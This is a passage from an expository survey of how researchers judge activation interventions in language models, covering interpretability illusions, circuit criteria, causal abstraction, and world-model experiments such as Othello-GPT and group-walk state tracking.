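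In each of four models, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of these neurons and found that 68 of the 81 later components they could test responded with a reliable slope, which was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well. The size of each slope correlated with how closely the component's weights lined up with those of the main neurons, as a fixed connection would produce.

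The evidence covers one task and one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes, so some of that circuit's backup heads may still be inactive until the name movers are removed.

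## Judging an activation intervention when no correct answer is known

Researchers who edit a language model's activations usually have no reference response like those available for weather emulators. For example, Gong et al. and Ahmad et al. disagree about why other components make up for the loss of important ones, and neither group can look up how the model should behave after the ablation. Researchers instead check whether the output changes as intended, whether other outputs stay the same, whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour, and whether the effect depends on the strength of the edit and on the model's training.

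### The output moves as intended

For the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, the intended change is a rise in the score for "Paris" relative to "Rome". One measure is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the intended answer. Another is the fractional fall in the logit difference,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and above 100% if the model comes to prefer the intended answer.

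This criterion rules out activations that merely correlate with the landmark, which a probe cannot do. But an activation may influence the output only because of the experiment. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a small network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

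The signal passes through $h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ could change the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch only the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, replacing the activation's component along $v$ and leaving the rest unchanged. With an original input of 1 and a patch from the input 5, the hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output that the input 5 gives, although $v$ carries nothing to the output in an ordinary run. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$ and writes part of it into $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

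### The illusion in GPT-2 small

MLP layers are a likely place for such illusions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues studied the name task (Mary, John and the drink), in which the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task.

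Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the intended answer when patched, to that MLP and to the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that does not affect later components. For the residual stream, which many components read, they considered only the effect on the name movers.

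| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction moved the logit difference almost halfway to zero, while swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences used names and templates absent from the search. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

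The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to supply the name's position also write to this direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test. In the copying network, both groups agree that $h_3$ is the right answer. But its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test $h_3$ would be an illusion too. Activations normally vary in directions that don't affect later components, and Wu and colleagues think the findings reflect how networks spread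 information over many units.

They also regard a switch rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Their own search reached switch rates of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. They add that the fall in logit difference can be misleading. If a model chooses between two names and the probability of the right one drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components usually contribute to one answer, so three with this much influence would together change it.

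Wu and colleagues are right that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test, but their objection doesn't account for the direction found in random weights or the contrast between 46.7% and −8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) treats the effect as one the network doesn't produce itself, because swapping the whole activation leaves the dormant part unchanged. Comparing with the whole activation isn't a clean test either, since the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole stream.

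Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead carry the name's position twice, with opposite effects that cancel. They find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to do the same. The MLP result is therefore good evidence of what an experimenter can make the layer do, but poor evidence of what it does in an ordinary run.

### Unrelated outputs stay the same

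An edit that makes a model answer "Rome" to every question would pass the first criterion. Experimenters therefore also run the edited model on prompts that the edit should not affect. Wu and colleagues make this objection to another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who searched for a direction in GPT-2 XL using a single pair of facts. Many directions could make a model give one particular answer, but most would probably fail on other facts.

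The Golden Gate Bridge feature fails this criterion. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3 Sonnet, with the feature turned up, steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge. The feature may still represent the bridge, since at normal strength it responds to the bridge in several languages and in images, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. An edit far beyond the normal range can disturb unrelated answers even if the experimenter has identified the feature correctly.

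Conversely, a precise edit can still reveal little about where a model stores a fact. Causal tracing, a form of patching with noise, led Meng and colleagues to the MLP layers. Their 2022 editing method, ROME, changes the output weights $W$ of one MLP to $W + ab^{\mathsf T}$, with the vectors $a$ and $b$ chosen to give one subject a new answer while changing other outputs as little as possible.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests whether tracing predicts where edits succeed. The researchers first predicted each edit's success from the layer alone, then added the tracing result for that fact and layer. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance, whichever editing method they used. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number restored in tracing, made little difference. The relationship was strongest in a task that, like tracing, used the noised subject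 as input, but tracing still explained only about 3% of the variance there.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation that compares ROME with an intervention on activations. For an MLP activation $x$, ROME adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. Removing the component of $x$ along a vector $v$, whose length need not be 1, adds $-(v\cdot x)\,Wv$, where $W$ is the layer's output matrix. They looked for a $v$ that makes the two additions nearly equal, and often found one. Part of $v$ lies in directions that $W$ ignores, so it can be chosen to make $v\cdot x$ track $-b\cdot x$ without changing $Wv$. When they removed that part, the edits had almost no effect, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer. ROME can therefore change the model's answer through a normally dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact.

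A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact, because the residual stream carries an answer through many layers and an experimenter may be able to overwrite it at any of them. Tracing may still be right about where information passes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers judge a proposed circuit, the set of components that produces a behaviour, by three further criteria. Let $F(A)$ be a model's average logit difference when only the components in $A$ work normally and the rest are ablated. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$:

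| Criterion | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $F(C) \approx F(M)$ | a circuit without an essential part |
| Completeness | $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of components in $C$ | a circuit without the backups |
| Minimality | for each component $c$ in $C$, there is a set $K$ such that $F(C \setminus K)$ changes noticeably when $c$ is removed too | a circuit with idle parts |

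A circuit for the name task that includes the three name movers but not their backups could be faithful but incomplete. If the name movers were removed from both, the circuit would lose the right answer but the whole model would not. Minimality matters because the whole model is always faithful and complete.

Researchers cannot check every set $K$, since a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets. Heimersheim and Nanda note that much research tests only whether a circuit is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest. To confirm a circuit, they recommend patching corrupted activations into every component outside it, using prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions.

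Faithfulness scores also depend on how the ablation is done. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found these scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, so a score partly reflects the researcher's method. It also cites evidence that scores of a similar kind can rise even when neither the model's predictions nor the explanation changes.

The search for a circuit has the same weakness. Zhang and Nanda patched one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. When they measured the effect by probability or logit difference, they detected at most one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer, whether they corrupted the prompts with noise or by replacing a name. Using noise also made one helpful early head appear harmful.

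### The effect grows smoothly with dose

An experimenter can vary the strength of an edit and check whether the output changes gradually. A gradual change makes it less likely that the effect comes from an extreme activation that breaks the model.

The illusory direction in the copying network passes this test perfectly. If the experimenter changes the input from $x$ to $x'$ by patching only a fraction $t$ of the difference along $v$, the output is

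$$y = x + t\,(x' - x),$$

a straight line from the old answer to the new one. Patching $h_3$ gives exactly the same line, so dose cannot distinguish the path that the network uses from the one it doesn't.

A real mechanism can also fail the test. A component that acts as a switch would have no effect below a threshold, just as Pangu-Weather's weakest Atlantic lows did not intensify. The result also depends on the measure, because steering that shifts the log odds steadily can make the probability jump, as in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments.

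### Causal abstraction

If a test only checks that an output moves in the right direction, many explanations can fit the result. Causal abstraction is stricter because the model's output must match the one a proposed algorithm predicts after the algorithm's variables change.

Suppose a network computes $(a+b)\times c$, and a researcher thinks it first calculates the sum $S = a+b$ and then multiplies by $c$. The base input is $(1, 2, 3)$, whose answer is 9, and the source input is $(4, 5, 6)$, whose answer is 54. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs this hypothesized algorithm on the base input but gives $S$ its value from the source, which is 9. The algorithm returns $9 \times 3 = 27$. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether it also returns 27.

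Here are three networks that always give the right product when nobody intervenes:

| Network | Hidden values for base and source | Output rule | Swapped value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds first | $S$: 3 and 9; $c$: 3 and 6 | $S \times c$ | $S$ | 27 |
| Multiplies first | $ac$: 3 and 24; $bc$: 6 and 30 | $ac + bc$ | $ac$ or $bc$ | 30 or 33 |
| Mixed | $p = S+c$: 6 and 15; $q = S-c$: 0 and 3 | $(p^2 - q^2)/4$ | $p$ or $q$ | 56.25 or 6.75 |
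| Mixed | the same | the same | the combination $(p+q)/2$ | 27 |

Both networks compute the same function, but only the first matches the algorithm. In the mixed network, neither unit holds the sum, but the combination $(p+q)/2$ does. DAS looks for combinations like this one in networks with thousands of units by learning a rotation of the activation space and swapping values along the rotated axes.

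Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network gives the predicted output. Wu and colleagues call this percentage the interchange intervention accuracy. At 100%, the algorithm faithfully describes the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. The predicted output of 27 is neither the base answer nor the source answer, so a swap that only copied the source answer, 54, would count as a failure.

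Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ a map that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Each intervention $i$ on the network has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm, and the two must agree:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

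They propose this as an account of what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares large networks to the weather because both contain many connected variables with nonlinear dynamics, and notes that researchers have already applied the theory to weather patterns.

Causal abstraction checks a network's output against a definite answer, but that answer comes from the researcher's algorithm. If the network had learned that $2 \times 3 = 7$ and the algorithm also gave 7, the network's outputs after activation swaps could still match the algorithm's every time.

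### Random directions and untrained networks

A common control repeats the edit with a random direction of the same length. If the random edit has about as large an effect as the original, the chosen direction has no special role. This control is easy to pass in a large activation space because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters. A direction found by gradient descent will almost always have a larger effect, even in a network with random weights. A fairer control runs the same search on an untrained network.

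*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows how badly this can go when the translation between network and algorithm is flexible. Consider the network that multiplies first, and suppose that it also stores $c$ in a unit that nothing reads. A flexible map can re-describe its three hidden numbers as

$$S = \frac{ac+bc}{c}, \qquad r = \frac{ac}{ac+bc}, \qquad c.$$

For the base input, these are 3, 1/3 and 3. Swapping in $S = 9$ and translating back gives $ac = 9$ and $bc = 18$, so the network returns 27. The same calculation works for any pair of inputs made of positive numbers. The interchange accuracy is therefore 100% even though the network never adds $a$ and $b$, because the map does the division and multiplication that make the result correct.

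This would fail without the unread copy of $c$. The inputs $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(3, 6, 1)$ both give the hidden values $(3, 6)$, but swapping in $S = 9$ should give 27 for the first and 9 for the second. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore assumes in its theorem that each layer preserves all the information in the input, and shows that this is almost certain for untrained language models if rounding is ignored.

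Its experiments follow a language model with 410 million parameters through training. The model starts to solve the name task at about step 3,000, but the most flexible map is nearly perfect throughout, even on the untrained model. Linear maps come close to that only when the model has finished training. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes score higher than the model itself on the task.

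*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps find false pathways. In one of its tasks, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations gave less room for such errors but failed on harder tasks, so researchers cannot avoid the problem just by choosing the simplest map.

Testing on new material helps more. When the training and test sentences for the name task contained different names, the flexible map scored poorly, which suggests that it had memorised details of the training names. Wu and colleagues insist on training DAS with many examples and testing it on others. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to study which maps to allow is through generalisation and prediction. A map that works on unseen names is better evidence, although the illusory MLP direction also passed such a test.

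### Several explanations pass the same tests

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable if no incompatible one meets the same standards. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but propose different computations. In small trained networks, the researchers found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. When they started from an algorithm instead, they could locate it in more than one place in the network.

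Geiger and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. One circuit compares $A_1$ with $A_2$, compares $A_3$ with $A_4$, and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. A second circuit makes only the first comparison and computes the same final answer directly from all four inputs. The first comparison and the final answer together determine the comparison of $A_3$ with $A_4$, so the second circuit has an exact translation into the first. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in a network each variable is represented.

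Wu and colleagues accept that one network can have several descriptions. For example, a network that computes $x - x + x$ copies its input in two ways, and neither description is false. This reply is reasonable when the descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to say that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

To support such a claim, the researcher needs an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different outputs. Swapping $S$ distinguishes the network that adds first from the one that multiplies first, much as breaking the balance between height and wind revealed which weather emulator was wrong. The choice also matters outside research. *Explanation Multiplicity* varies seven defensible analysis choices and traces their effects on the statement a company would file with a regulator.

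### Activations that no prompt produces

Swapping part of an activation can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose two units $(u, w)$ always have the values $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. Copying the first unit from one state into the other gives $(1, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$. If a later neuron computes $\max(0,\, u + w - 1.5)$, it outputs 0 in every ordinary run but 0.5 when both units are 1. The experiment's result would then include the effect of a neuron that is normally inactive.

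*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a neuron a hidden pathway. It counts an edited activation as divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that the model naturally produces for inputs of the intended kind. Mean ablation can produce a divergent activation even though it averages natural ones. In the example, the average of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which no prompt produces.

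Divergence from natural activations is harmless if it lies only in directions that do not affect behaviour, but it undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway. The size of the edit is not enough to distinguish the two cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching along a single direction can open such a pathway even though it never changes an activation by more than the full difference between the two natural activations.

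Off-distribution states can be useful tests. The low-pressure system without wind that Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather was unusual, but theory predicted what should follow. With a language model, an experimenter usually has no such prediction and can't tell whether an odd response to an unnatural activation reflects the model's normal mechanism or a hidden pathway.

### Control or consequences

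Researchers also disagree about what an intervention must do to show that a model uses an internal state. Some think a controlled change in the output is enough. Beckmann and Queloz, for example, say the Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits".

The steering result doesn't quite support that description. Beckmann and Queloz cite a stricter condition from the philosophical literature, that the model's use of a feature must help explain its success at a task. Raising a feature to ten times its maximum shows that the feature can influence what the model writes. A more relevant test would be to turn the feature off and see whether the model gets worse at answering questions about the bridge.

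On the other view, the model's outputs must also reflect the consequences of the edited state. If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 that found that editing a single fact often fails to have the expected effect on logically related facts. An edit that fails in this way controls one answer, but the model doesn't infer related facts from it.

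This stricter standard can also produce false positives. An edit that only makes words associated with Rome more likely would raise the score for "Italy". A better question, such as whether the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in the same country, would combine the edited fact with an unedited one. After a successful edit the answer should be no, which an association with Rome alone would not produce.

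An intervention that fails to produce the expected change also needs careful interpretation. A model might store "the tower is in Paris" and "the tower is in France" separately and use both. Changing the first would then leave the second unchanged. This would show that the model doesn't derive the country from the city, but not that the edited activation was unused.

Two 2026 studies of released models illustrate the difference. Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and tested Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. They applied a demanding form of the control standard, because they also predicted how much the answers would change. The rhyme swaps in *Where's the Plan?* come closer to the consequence standard, since the Qwen3 models had to carry the change through a whole line of verse, but the swaps test only one consequence.

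The control standard is sufficient for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. The consequences of an edit matter more for the correspondence claim, which requires internal variables to update as the real ones would. Logic can partly replace the physical theory that weather researchers use, because it determines some of these consequences. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the tower must also be in Italy, but logic doesn't determine whether Gustave Eiffel's company built it or whether Paris has another tower in its place.

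## Language models trained on worlds whose true state is known

Logic determines only a few of the consequences of editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, whereas the rules of a board game determine every consequence of an edit for the next move. Researchers have therefore trained language models on text generated by a game, a programming language or a street map, where they know the true state behind every token. If they change that state inside the network, they can work out the correct response from the rules and compare the network's response with it. For ACE2, an emulator trained to imitate the physics-based model EAMv3, EAMv3 itself provided the response to compare against.

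### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose it is black's turn, A4 is empty, B4 holds a white disc and C4 a black one. Black may play A4, which turns B4 black. If B4 were already black, A4 would trap nothing along that row, and the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line.

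In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model never received the board, the colours or the rules. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a set of about 140,000 championship games.

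On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained model. To test whether the random-game model had memorised move lists, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the full test set was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7% on the random-game model and 9.4% on the championship model, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

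Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probe to edit the board. They took a partial game, chose one disc, and moved the activation $x$ until the probe reported the opposite colour:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),\, B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board with one disc changed, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between the two, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They made the edit at the last move's position after layer 4 and repeated it after each later layer, because those layers otherwise take in information about the original board and partly undo the change.

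If the edited board allows $N$ legal moves, the model's top $N$ predictions should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move in the top $N$ and each legal move missing from it as an error. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so it adds two errors. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board, or about 1.3 illegal moves. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12, or one illegal move in about 17 boards.

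They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards resemble the unbalanced states of the two-variable atmosphere. They never appear in the training games, but the rules still determine which moves are legal. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which openings would have no basis for predicting the legal moves on these boards.

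The way Li and colleagues found the edit also makes the result more convincing. Their gradient descent targeted only the probe's output and never used the list of legal moves, so the Othello predictions could have failed to match the edited board. They matched it almost every time. The alignment search that Makelov and colleagues criticised, by contrast, looked for any direction that produced the intended answer.

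Li and colleagues also changed one square at a time to map how much each square contributes to a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that make the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

### Mine and yours

A flexible probe can compute things that the network itself doesn't, so the failure of the linear probes weakened the evidence. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white.

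The two descriptions contain the same information, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let $m$ be $+1$ for the mover's own disc and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $p$ be $+1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The disc is black when $(m, p)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and white when it is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. Suppose a linear probe computes $w_1 m + w_2 p + b$ and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. The results for the two black cases add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The results for the two white cases also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be zero or negative, which is a contradiction.

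Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", compared with about 75% when they were labelled by colour. The relative encoding suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are described as "mine" and "yours".

Nanda and colleagues could then edit the model's representation of the board without gradient descent, by adding the probe's direction for the new state to the activation at every layer.

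| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change who owns a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo the capture of a disc on the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The last edit used a separate direction that marks which discs have just changed colour. It worked less well than the others, but it shows that the network also represents part of the change from one board to the next.

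Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits. Later researchers found the linear encoding even in a network with one layer and one attention head.

### One board or many local rules

Beckmann and Queloz present Othello-GPT as a clear case of a network with an internal model of something external. The main objection is that the network seems to compute the board with a large collection of separate rules, each tied to particular squares. A programmer would instead write one procedure that finds trapped discs along any line.

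For example, one neuron in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right because a disc at A4 often captures along that row. When B4 and C4 were not captured, the rule is wrong and other neurons have to correct it.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of questions such as "is C4 empty?", to predict the neuron's activation from the true board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the activations of the rule-like neurons with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy fell sharply when they used average values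 instead.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons act on the patterns that the trees describe. For each square, they chose two lines that can make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set the neurons for one line to zero and looked at positions where only one of the two lines was present. The move's probability dropped below a tenth of its original value in 29% of positions with the targeted line and 9% of positions with the other line, so the effect is partly specific to the pattern. Because the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in most positions, even with the targeted line, they infer that the network has other mechanisms that their trees miss.

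The network's behavior late in the game is further evidence for local rules. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layers at which the full board and the legal moves can be read. From about move 30, the legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the board, which would not happen if the network always worked out the board before deriving the moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, because fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move.

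Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the random-game model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. The model's top choice is still almost always legal. The board probes also become less accurate late in the game, as one would expect if approximate rules work less well on a crowded board.

Editing the board representation changes the model's moves, so the representation isn't a by-product that the rest of the network ignores. This holds even after move 30, when the network often seems to compute the legal moves before the board state. Singh and colleagues also removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations and trained new linear probes on the remainder. The new probes did no better than chance, so that layer probably has no second linear copy of the board, though it could have a nonlinear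 one.

The edits don't show how the network computes the board, because a network with one set of local rules for writing the board and another for reading it would respond to them in the same way as a network with a single general procedure. They also don't show whether the network updates an edited board correctly, because both groups scored only the next prediction. For the correspondence claim, the edits are good evidence that internal variables match the real ones, but very little evidence that those variables change by the real law.

 

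As evidence against a world model, the local rules matter more for the correspondence claim than for the response claim. Othello has one capture rule, whereas the network has many approximations to it. The response claim concerns only outputs, so a collection of rules that covers nearly every case satisfies it nearly everywhere.

### Editing one part of a state and making the next move

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested the update directly. They used a world with just eight states, the elements of a finite group, which is a set with a multiplication rule. One of their two groups consists of $1$, $i$, $j$, $k$ and their negatives, with

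$$i^2 = j^2 = k^2 = -1, \qquad ij = k,\quad jk = i,\quad ki = j.$$

Swapping the order of two different letters changes the sign, so $ji = -k$. A walk starts at $1$, and each move multiplies the current state from the left by $i$, $j$, $-i$ or $-j$.

The letter of the current state is easy to work out because, unlike the sign, it doesn't depend on the order of the moves. The moves $i$ then $j$ lead to $ji = -k$, while $j$ then $i$ lead to $ij = k$. Shih and colleagues call the sign the hidden bit because counting the moves isn't enough to determine it.

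They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to write down the state after every move. They then edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the sign. The edit moved the activation, within a small set of directions, from its average for the written sign toward its average for the opposite sign, and left the written token unchanged. If the model uses the edited value as a state, it should apply the next move to that value.

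| Next move | Next state from the written state $k$ | Next state from the edited state $-k$ |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ | $-j$ | $j$ |
| $j$ | $i$ | $-i$ |

An edit that only made the model more likely to write a plus sign would give the right answer for move $i$ and the wrong one for move $j$. Experimenters can therefore test both moves to tell whether an edit changed the state or only the answer.

The model's next sign followed the edited state in 80% of cases in this group and 91% in the other group. The same kind of edit in a random direction succeeded about 2% of the time. When Shih and colleagues changed the move, the model's answer generally changed with it. They also copied in an activation from a different walk, whose next sign was the opposite of the correct one. The model followed the move in its input 80% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second. Results were similar in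 a second model, Mistral-7B.

The effect also lasted beyond one step. When the model generated its own list of states, its final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second. These figures cover only runs in which the model had written every state correctly before the edit (46% of runs in the first group and 77% in the second).

This is better evidence of an update than the Othello edits, but it tests only part of the rule. Reversing the sign of the current state reverses the sign of the next one, whatever the move, so the model only has to carry the sign through the multiplication. Editing the letter would be a harder test, because the letter determines whether a move reverses the sign.

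The model had also written the state into its text, so it could read the state there instead of remembering it. Shih and colleagues trained other models on the same walks with only the final answer. Those models, and models not trained on the walks, scored at chance on the editing test. The experiment shows that training on written intermediate states can create a variable that the model reads and updates, but not that language models ordinarily have one.

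### Programs that the model writes but never runs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a language model trained on programs whose intermediate states never appear in the text. The programs control a robot on an eight-by-eight grid with five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each training example shows five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. After training on 500,000 examples, the 350-million-parameter model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new grid pairs.

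They then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction the model wrote. The probes became more accurate as the model got better at writing correct programs. But if the activations encoded only the starting grid and the instructions so far, a probe could have learned to work out the robot's state by running the program.

To test whether the activations contained only a list of instructions, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "left" and "right". In the other, they reassigned all five instructions, so that "turn right" means "move forward" and "put down a marker" means "turn left". They traced the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes on the original activations. If the activations contained only the list, the new probes should have done as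 well as the old ones.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the original meanings. In the reassigned version, however, all five instructions turn or move the robot, whereas only three did before, so its path may be harder for any probe to follow. The swapped version avoids this problem, but there the best probe's accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points. A small fall would be expected even if the activations did contain the true state, because the swapped path is often a mirror image of the original and a probe can easily convert one into the other. The result slightly favours Jin and Rinard's conclusion.

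The paper calls this an intervention, but it changes the meanings on which the probe trains and leaves the model's activations and outputs the same. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the state is present, but it can't show whether the model uses the state to choose its next instruction.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A researcher can also test a language model trained on a known world without examining the model's internals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states, in which each token either leads from one state to another or is invalid. They point out that a model can predict valid tokens almost perfectly without tracking the state at all.

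One example is a game with seven columns, each of which holds up to 1,000 discs. Players drop discs into any column that has room until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh ignores the board, but its predictions are all valid on more than 99% of possible boards because no column is full.

Testing sequences of moves can reveal errors in the model that testing single moves misses. Suppose a column can hold 1,000 discs, and the first column holds 998 on one board and 999 on another. Any single move is valid on both boards, but dropping two consecutive discs into the first column is valid only on the board with 998. By a classic theorem about such systems, any two different states have some sequence that is valid from only one of them, provided that the description of the system contains no redundant states.

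Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests:

- **Compression:** two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations.
- **Distinction:** two histories that lead to different states should differ in exactly the continuations that the rules say they should.

Both tests are necessary. The model that ignores the board treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly but fails the distinction test. A model that treated every history as a new state would fail the compression test.

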